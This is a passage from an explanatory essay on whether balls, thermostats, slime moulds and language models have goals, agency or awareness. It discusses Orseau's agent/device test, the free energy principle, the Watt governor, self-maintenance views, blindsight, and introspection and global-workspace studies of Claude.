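In one case, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. These moves have a probability of e^(−18.16), or about one in 77 million, under the device description, and e^(−11.31), or about one in 82,000, under the agent description. They are about 940 times more likely under the agent description, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9 per cent. The device description gives them a lower probability because its probability is spread over the many other walks it could also fit.

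The table gives the exponents for several walks. Lower numbers mean a better fit. The percentages follow from the formula.

| Walk | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 99.9% |
| Towards one balloon, then to another; goal may change | 64.49 | 30.30 | over 99.9% |
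| The same walk; goal must stay fixed | 64.49 | 92.14 | almost 0 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

When the triangle runs in circles or along the walls, the device description fits better. A rule to turn right at a wall explains the walk along the walls more simply than saying that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

The two rows for the change of balloon describe the same moves, but an observer who has considered that agents might change their minds concludes that the triangle is an agent, while one who hasn't concludes that it is a device. The random walk shows a different limitation. A fair four-sided die would give any particular walk of 100 steps an exponent of 138.6, which is better than either description achieves. "92 per cent likely to be a device" therefore means only that the device description fits less badly than the agent description.

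Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that suggests moves without searching ahead. Its physical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This difference strongly favors the intentional stance even though the network only reacts to the board, so comparing how simple the descriptions are doesn't measure planning or anything else about how a system works inside. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

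The answer also depends on how the observer judges programs. A device can have a planner built into its program, so if we judge programs only by length, calling the system an agent shortens its description by at most the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest counting running time too. Planning takes a lot of time, and an observer with a faster computer might reasonably give that time less weight.

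### Where does the thermostat end?

Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They start with four conditions for agency, adapted from Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a decision the observer has to make first. They call these decisions together a reference frame.

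The boundary between a system and its surroundings can shift, as in the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If she is feeling her way through a dark room, it makes sense to count the stick as part of her, but if she is examining the stick, it belongs to her surroundings. Whether something is the source of an action depends on which causes we include. A bird that flaps its wings is acting and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball hardly is, but the causal test for agents gives a result only after someone has chosen the variables. Attributing goals requires a rule for excluding trivial ones, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A program that turns left at red doors and right at blue ones adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if we require its rule to change.

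Abel and colleagues call these decisions arbitrary, but their examples support only the weaker conclusion that someone has to make them. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and perhaps 205 relative to the track. But in every frame the driver's cab reaches the next station before she does, and the train is plainly the better frame for predicting when she will reach the buffet car. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose a frame for its predictive power, and if that is right, the choice isn't arbitrary.

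Observers with different frames also have to agree about the behaviour that makes the word "agent" useful. They may disagree about whether the thermostat is the box on the wall or the whole heating system, and about whether to call it an agent or a device. But they must still predict that the room will return to 20°C after someone shuts the window, and that it will settle at 18°C if someone turns the dial down to 18. By contrast, they must agree that a ball in a bowl won't climb over a ridge to reach a deeper dip, whatever frame they use.

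Ohmura and colleagues also object to the intentional stance, arguing that it predicts behaviour without identifying the mechanism and that observers who assume a particular kind of agency may overlook whatever doesn't fit it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who stops at prediction, but we can also look for a state inside the system that carries the goal and check whether changing it redirects the behaviour. It does for the thermostat's dial setting and for the routes that researchers read from the Sokoban network and rewrote. These goals are useful to an observer, but they also correspond to states in the system that don't depend on the observer's interpretation.

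### Everything that lasts

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, seems to offer a way to attribute goals to a system without relying on an observer. Friston, Da Costa and Parr claim in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that any "thing" that reaches a certain kind of steady state behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside it. Informally, they say that "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". If this were literally true, everything that exists would have primitive intelligence.

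The argument begins with the probability of finding a system in each of its states over a long time. Take the bowl with two dips, and suppose that random jolts keep the ball moving through the syrup. It will spend most of its time low down. If T measures the strength of the jolts, the probability p of finding it at position x is proportional to e^(−h(x)/T), so

−ln p(x) = h(x)/T + a constant.

The left side is called surprisal, and it is large for improbable states. With T = 0.2, the ball is about 20 times as likely to be at the bottom of the deep dip as at the bottom of the shallow one. Because surprisal rises and falls with height, a ball that rolls downhill also moves towards less surprising states. However, this tells us nothing new about the ball, because we worked out which states are surprising from where the ball goes. (In general there can also be a circulating motion that leaves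 surprisal unchanged, like water going round a drain without sinking.)

The next step is to draw a boundary that divides the states of the world into internal states, external states, and the sensory and active states between them. The states in between form a Markov blanket if, once we know them, the internal states give us no further information about the external ones. In a cell, the membrane might be the blanket. Each state of the blanket then corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. We can pair the two and interpret the average internal state as a belief about what is outside. Similarly, we could label each height of the mercury in a thermometer with the temperatures that usually go with it.

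Variational free energy measures how well such a belief fits. For an input and its possible causes c, it is

F = −ln p(input) + Σ q(c) ln( q(c) / p(c | input) ),

where q(c) is the probability the belief gives to each cause. The last term is zero if the belief is correct and positive otherwise.

Suppose a householder hears scratching in the attic on one night in ten. The cause is a mouse 80 per cent of the time and a branch 20 per cent. If he thinks the two equally likely, F is 2.30 + 0.22 = 2.53. If he changes his estimate to 80 and 20, F falls to 2.30. He can lower it further only by changing the input. Once he has caught the mouse and the house is quiet, as it is on nine nights out of ten, F is about 0.11. Perception and action therefore both reduce F, which is why the idea attracts many neuroscientists. The householder really has a belief about mice, but according to the principle, much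 simpler things can be described as if they had beliefs too.

### A governor that expects

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, applied the description to the Watt governor, a device that regulates steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve a little, so the engine slows down. Philosophers have argued about the governor since the 1990s, when Tim van Gelder used it to show that a system can regulate something without representing or computing anything.

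In the standard equations, the arms settle at an angle ψ₀ from the vertical, where

cos ψ₀ = G/k and (spindle speed)² = g / (l cos ψ₀).

G is the load on the engine, k is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's driving force, and l is the length of the arms. With arms 20 cm long and G/k = 0.5, the arms settle at 60° and the spindle turns about 95 times a minute. If the load falls by a fifth, they settle at about 66° and the spindle turns about 106 times a minute. So the engine's steady speed depends on the load, and nothing in the governor stores a target speed.

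Baltieri and colleagues then described the same machine as an agent that predicts its own inputs. Its "observation" is the angle ψ of the arms, and its "model" of the engine consists of two equations:

ψ = x + z,
x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w.

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, x′ is its rate of change, and z and w stand for uncertainty. In words, the governor "believes" that the hidden state always returns to ψ₀, at a rate α. Its free energy is then roughly a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. If α is very large, the estimate of x goes to ψ₀ at once, and the only error left is the difference between ψ and ψ₀. The agent can reduce this error only by acting. With suitable constants, the rule for its action a is

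da/dt = −sin(ψ₀) · (k/I) · (ψ − ψ₀),

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes of speed. This is exactly the usual equation for how the engine speeds up or slows down when the arms are close to their resting angle. The governor therefore behaves as if it expected its arms to be at ψ₀ and used the valve to make this come true.

Baltieri and colleagues think it would be a "category mistake" to look for this model inside the governor. The terms z and w express an observer's uncertainty, and α is very large because the calculation requires it. No part of the machine corresponds to any of them. They compare the mistake to saying that an electron works out its distance from another electron, computes the force and then applies it. They also note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls. They argue that if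 virtually any system can be described as reducing its prediction errors, the description may explain little about cognition, though they still value it as a mathematical tool.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) responds by distinguishing being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor can be a model of its engine, because the angle of its arms corresponds to the engine's speed. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them has a model, which may let it imagine things that aren't happening. The paper adds that we are justified in saying a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions. This seems right, and it leaves the governor in the same position as the stone. We can't predict anything from the governor's "beliefs" that we couldn't already predict from its mechanics, because we derived the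 beliefs from the mechanics.

### How much follows from persisting?

The critics also doubt that the mathematics applies to everything that persists. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) found that papers had defined the Markov blanket in two different ways. One definition requires that internal and external states don't act on each other directly, and the other that they are statistically independent once we know the states in between. The paper describes systems that meet each definition but not the other, as well as a system that meets both but violates the central theorem in its original form.

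Another problem concerns the last term in F, the gap between the belief and the correct answer. The original argument was that the belief must be correct because the gap stops changing as the system's states vary. But a constant gap need not be zero, just as a clock can always be seven minutes slow. Biehl and colleagues conclude that the theory's talk of inference wasn't sufficiently justified, though they add that its general ideas may still be worth pursuing. Their criticism doesn't affect work that assumes an agent minimizes free energy and studies what it would do.

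Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none "confound" the principle. They accepted that neither definition of the blanket implies the other, and said that the principle applies only where both hold, which early versions had not made explicit. They also said that a system whose belief stays some distance from the correct answer is doing approximate rather than exact inference. Requiring both definitions is reasonable but narrows the claim, since persistence alone is no longer enough. Allowing approximate inference makes the claim easier to meet, and if the distance can be any size, we learn little about what a system gets right from hearing that it is "approximately inferring".

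*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how narrow the claim has become by working through the simplest systems that could qualify, in which all influences are weak and proportional, with some random noise. The required conditions held only for a very small range of settings. In particular, sensing and acting had to mirror each other, which would be very unusual in a living thing because its influence on its surroundings is seldom like their influence on it.

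Aguilera and colleagues also argue that the principle is little help in predicting what a qualifying system will do, because it describes an average over many histories that share the same present boundary. For example, if half the people passing a lamp-post are walking east and half west, at the same pace, their average velocity there is zero. But nobody stops at the lamp-post, and to predict where a particular person will go next, we need to know where she came from, which the average leaves out.

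In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous but say that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, especially where each is lowest. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) grants that the criticisms are mathematically correct but denies that they are fatal. He proposes restating the principle in terms of paths through time instead of states at a moment. This would describe the people at the lamp-post better, because a path includes where someone came from. He presents much of this as conjecture.

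Sakthivadivel also concedes that the principle reveals little of interest about linear systems, in which every response is proportional to its cause. Such a system just settles to a fixed point on average, and he thinks the principle becomes informative when the most likely state itself moves and the system has to follow it. The governor near its resting angle is a linear system, and so is a ball near the bottom of a smooth bowl. On this defence, then, the principle reveals little of interest about some of the simplest things one might hope to call slightly intelligent.

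### Something to lose

Goals might also belong to a system, regardless of who is watching, if the system needs them to stay in existence. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defended a view of this kind in 2009. As Ohmura and colleagues summarize it, an agent must define its own identity, set its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A cell makes its own membrane and dies if the membrane fails, whereas an observer can choose where to draw a thermostat's boundary.

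López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the standards we use to say that things are going well for them have different origins. A thermostat's purpose comes from its designer or user. The parts of an organism have a purpose because they help maintain the organization that keeps those parts working. Citing Jaeger and colleagues (2024), López-Díaz and Gershenson write that such an organization can distinguish disturbances that matter to it from those that don't, and act to preserve the conditions of its own existence.

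López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four properties that other writers often conflate. A system is autonomous if it keeps rebuilding the structures that constrain its own processes, using matter from outside. It is goal-directed if its behavior tends to keep it viable. It is an agent if it also adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can change the standards by which it will count as viable in future. They don't arrange these properties in a hierarchy, and they don't think internal purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine. They also criticize the free energy principle because it fits pendulums, power grids and candles as well as organisms, without distinguishing which of them produce their own boundaries.

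A candle flame is a harder case for this view than a stone. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen, so the flame helps to maintain the conditions it needs. But it doesn't make the wick or the candle, and when the wax runs low, it can't move to another candle or burn more slowly to make the fuel last. The flame may have the beginnings of self-maintenance, but it doesn't respond to the danger of going out.

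A slime mould rebuilds its own membrane and tubes, and needs food to do so. It can respond to a shortage in more than one way, such as sending out new branches or withdrawing from a barren area. On this account, food is good for the slime mould whether or not anyone is watching, and finding food is its own goal. This is a reason to treat the slime mould differently from a ball in a channel, which search efficiency K could not provide. But the experiments with two strips of oats don't show that it anticipates anything, because a rule based on what it has already found fits its movements well. By López-Díaz and Gershenson's definitions, those experiments give more support for calling the slime mould goal-directed than for calling it an agent.

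A language model doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Its weights stay on a disk whether its answers are good or bad, and people pay for the electricity and replace broken chips. A company may withdraw a model that performs poorly, but a publisher may also stop printing a dull novel, and that doesn't give the novel a goal. A program that had to earn money to rent its computers, and stopped for good if it failed, would have something at stake in its own behaviour, though it would still depend on others to make the computers. On this account, such a program would have a stronger claim to goals of its own, regardless of how well it wrote.

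### Salmon, hunger strikers and delivery vans

One reply is that the goals of living things also came from outside. Natural selection gave the slime mould its need for sugar, much as engineers give a machine its goals, so it seems unfair to call only the slime mould's goals internal.

Defenders of the view can answer that they care about what a goal does now, not where it came from. Sugar keeps the slime mould alive, whatever happened to its ancestors, while a warm room does nothing to keep the thermostat running. This is a good answer, but it means they can no longer object to a machine's goals simply because people put them there. They have to argue instead that reaching those goals doesn't help keep the machine in existence.

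That condition excludes too much. A Pacific salmon uses up its body swimming upstream to spawn, and then dies. If we say it is maintaining its lineage rather than itself, the goal no longer belongs to the individual fish, which was supposed to be the thing with something to lose. A prisoner on hunger strike is even harder to fit, because she acts against the needs of her own metabolism for a goal that is clearly her own. López-Díaz and Gershenson's idea of open-endedness could help, since it allows a system to change what counts as its own viability. But if "viability" can include a political cause that the prisoner is willing to die for, it no longer means staying in existence. Self-maintenance therefore seems to be one way for a system to have goals of its own, but not a requirement.

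A goal that someone else set can also govern behaviour in detail. A delivery driver may not care whether a parcel arrives, but she still turns left because the address her company gave her is to the left, and if a road is closed she looks for another way there. The same is true of a language model asked to book the cheapest train to Lyon before noon, even though nothing bad happens to the model if it fails. If the first website doesn't work, it tries another, and if the user changes "Lyon" to "Lille", its searches change too. The goal is in the text the model is processing and affects what the model does, so an observer doesn't have to invent it.

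## Does intelligence require awareness?

When a language model books the cheapest train to Lyon, the traveller gets the same ticket whether or not the model was aware of anything. Some people argue from cases like this that intelligence is a capacity to solve problems and awareness is irrelevant to it. Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both fit this view, since a system's score on either would stay the same if we discovered it had feelings.

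The opposing argument is that an intelligent system must also understand what it is doing, and that nothing can mean anything to a system that could never be aware. On this view, only processing happens inside the model, and the traveller is the one who takes the output to be about Lyon.

"Awareness" in these arguments could mean experience, or it could mean access, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling action and speech. The first argument is much more convincing about experience than about access. A system that can put the same information to many uses can presumably solve more problems than one that can't, so access may be part of the capacity itself.

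### Wanting water

Searle defended the second argument with his connection principle, which says that a state can really be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. Kurthen and Linke (2010), in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, trace his reasoning to the idea that we always think of a thing in some particular way. For example, a man who knows no chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O. He would reach for the same glass either way, and Searle held that no outside description of his behaviour or neurons could settle which desire he has. While the desire is unconscious, it consists only of neurons in some condition. Searle concluded that it is still a desire for water because it could give rise to a conscious thought of water. A state that could never give rise to a conscious thought would have only the as-if content he attributed to running water.

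In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore object that Searle relies on being unable to think of anything besides potential consciousness that separates real content from as-if content. They say he gives no reason why that should be the difference rather than, for example, relative humidity.

They also doubt that every unconscious state could have been conscious. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, but you can't say it. If you then remember the word, your state has very different effects than before, so it may be a different state. In that case, the earlier state could never have been conscious.

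This criticism supports the claim that people follow unconscious rules, as linguists and psychologists say, but it gives less support to similar claims about machines. Fodor and Lepore point out that all those rules belong to creatures that are conscious at least sometimes. They find it plausible that a creature that could never be conscious couldn't have states about anything, though they add that nobody has explained why. If the claim is true, neither the ball nor any language model that could never be conscious could have such states.

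*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) offers the alternative that Searle couldn't think of. It draws on Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which defines content without reference to consciousness. Roughly, a signal in a frog's brain is about food if frogs have such signals because the signals helped earlier frogs catch food. Nothing in a ball is there because it helped earlier balls, so the ball has no content on this theory either. A trained network might have some, since training keeps the changes that reduce its errors.

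Searle could reply that the frog's history doesn't settle whether the signal means "food", "fly" or "small dark moving thing", because for the frog's ancestors these usually went together. This is the same problem he raises about water and H₂O. But consciousness doesn't obviously solve it, since a person can have a vivid experience of something small and dark without knowing what it is.

### Seeing without seeing

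Some people seem to have competence without awareness. The best-known cases are the blindsight patients mentioned earlier, who deny seeing things they can identify.

One of the first was DB, who reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed a light there and asked him to guess where it was. His eyes only sometimes moved to roughly the right place, but he pointed accurately with his finger, especially at larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O at well above chance, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*.

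Another patient, GY, lost the vision on his right side in a traffic accident when he was eight, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In one experiment, a black disc flashed in one of two short intervals, and he had to say which. Accuracy in such tasks varies widely. Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* puts the best results at over 90 per cent, where guessing would give 50. GY could sometimes tell which way something was moving almost without error.

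Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients do see, though very poorly and strangely, and are cautious about calling it seeing. Caution could produce the results, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the strength of a patient's visual signal averages 0 when the screen is blank and 2 when a disc appears, with a standard deviation of 1 each time. If he says "yes" only when the signal is above 4, he will report about 2 per cent of the discs. But if he has to say which of two intervals contained the disc, he can pick the one with the stronger signal and will be right 92 per cent of the time.

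Michel and Lau reply with an experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker images on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness in 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, which suggests that he wasn't simply more cautious there. However, his high bets on that side were a worse guide to when he was right. Phillips thinks GY may have applied a stricter standard to the blind side because the experience there was so unlike ordinary vision. Michel and Lau consider this ad hoc unless someone can say what else the supposed experience does.

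Other results favour Phillips. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could choose among four levels of clarity instead of "seen" and "not seen". Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All eight reported at least a few sensations in the blind field, and four did so often. One described feeling movement without seeing anything. These people were not selected for blindsight, so the study doesn't test it directly, but it shows how much a yes-or-no question can miss.

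It therefore remains uncertain whether anyone can see accurately without any experience. Loss of access is easier to demonstrate, and it limits how a person can use visual information. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. He could do the ordinary version of the task but did no better than chance at this one. He could use the information to answer directly, but he couldn't apply even a simple new rule to it.

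A monkey called Helen may have had access without experience, meaning that she knew what was in front of her but had no visual sensations. She had lost her visual cortex but learned to find her way around by sight. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes old films in which she stops at an obstacle, leans left, leans right and then goes left, as if weighing up the two routes. The films give some support to the idea that she knew what was in front of her, but we can't tell from her movements whether she had visual sensations.

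### A star in a mirror

Learning can also happen without the learner being able to report it. H.M. had an operation for epilepsy that left him unable to form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see it only in a mirror, which is difficult. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* reports that other patients with amnesia also learn this way. They respond faster when the places they have to react to follow a repeating pattern, though they show no awareness of the pattern.

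But H.M. was awake and could see the star. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* emphasizes that he also heard the instructions each day, understood them and used them. He forgot the sessions afterwards, but that doesn't mean he was unaware during them. Amnesia also limits this kind of learning. *Dissociable neural systems of sequence learning* describes studies in which patients with amnesia did worse than other people on more complex sequences.

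Blindsight and amnesia therefore show particular abilities working without report in people who are otherwise aware. They don't show that a creature that was never aware could have the same abilities, so they can't refute the weaker principle that Fodor and Lepore find plausible. The simulated springs described earlier are a clearer case of improvement without awareness, since nobody has any reason to think they are aware. But they improved at only one puzzle, and they needed only to yield a little under stress, which requires no understanding.

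### Looking for awareness in a network

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed assessing AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness. According to recurrent processing theory, for instance, conscious perception requires signals to loop back to earlier stages of processing. The team turned such requirements into a list of indicators and checked existing systems for them. They concluded that no system at the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) develops the method, using the indicators to adjust how confident we should be that a particular system is conscious rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

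Many of the indicators concern how a system processes and shares information, so they are most directly evidence about access. Treating them as evidence of experience requires assuming computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough to produce experience. Experts disagree widely about whether AI is conscious or soon could be. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent, while Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious.

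Asking a language model whether it is aware is little help, because it was trained on many descriptions of people's inner lives and can produce another. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) checked a model's reports against something the researcher already knew, in experiments at Anthropic in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated context, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time.

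That rate would mean little if models often reported injected thoughts that weren't there. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found a moderate rate of detection and no such false alarms in their tests. They think the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models, which could detect that something unusual had happened without reliably knowing what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things, such as an apple. So at least some models can tell that their activity has changed, but can't consistently tell what the change represents.

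### Soccer, rugby and seven

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a more general kind of access. They started from global workspace theory, in which information becomes accessible when the brain puts it in a shared "workspace" where many otherwise separate processes can use it.

The team worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts to find what the model is in a position to say, whether or not it is about to say it. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". Replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

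They then split the model's ordinary representation of each concept into two parts, one made up of these word patterns and the other containing everything else. The word patterns accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. But when they replaced that part with the same part from another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest.

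The researchers selected the patterns by their effect on the model's words, but the model also uses them for other things. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active, though neither word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed the word patterns, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

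The model also used information that wasn't in this workspace. It correctly continued a sentence with the adjective "unacceptable" while the pattern for "adjective" stayed inactive. That pattern became active only when the question was about the part of speech. People likewise put adjectives in the right place without thinking about grammar, and can usually name the part of speech if someone asks.

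These results suggest that a language model has access to only some of its information, and that this access helps it reason. The comparison with the brain is incomplete. Signals pass through the network in one direction for each word, whereas the brain's workspace is thought to depend on loops, and the model may not have the sharp competition for entry that the theory describes. Anthropic was also studying its own models, although the team revised the work partly in response to questions from two outside neuroscientists, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

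If awareness means access, "without awareness" is therefore a misleading description of a finished language model. It is still a fair description of the training that produced the model, because the network normally has no access to the error signal.

### Does experience need a living body?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for experience and thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. We can separate a program from its hardware and run it on another machine, but Seth argues that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is in the same way. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and their activity changes their structure. He also thinks that emotion and the basic sense of being a self come from the brain predicting and regulating the body, but a language model has no body to keep alive.

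Functionalists can accept these facts about brains and deny that experience depends on them. The dispute is partly about whether simulating experience would produce it. A computer that simulates an addition really adds, but a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Seth also needs to explain which features of life matter, since a person under general anaesthetic is alive but unconscious. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* compares functionalism with a similar biological view and questions whether we can judge that a particular AI system is conscious, even if functionalism allows it in principle.

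Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness and warns that we tend to assume they go together because they do in us. If he is right, a language model could be very intelligent without experiencing anything, which fits the first argument. In his view, its intelligence would not be a sign of experience.

### No help for the soap film

If the first argument is right and a system can be intelligent without conscious experience, then lacking it doesn't disqualify a soap film, but we would still need a reason to call the film intelligent. We would have to judge the film, like the ball, by how well it solves problems, and neither improves with practice.

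If the second argument is right, the ball and the film are excluded anyway, because neither could ever be aware. The dispute matters much more for a language model. If solving problems is enough, a model that can work out an unfamiliar task has some intelligence, whether or not it experiences anything. If real understanding requires at least the possibility of consciousness, we can't tell from the model's success whether it really understands.

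Access to information matters on either view. Using information in new ways is a large part of solving unfamiliar problems, and the evidence from GY and from Claude suggests that losing access to the information makes this harder. A slope makes a ball roll, but the ball has no comparable access to information about the slope that it could use in other ways.
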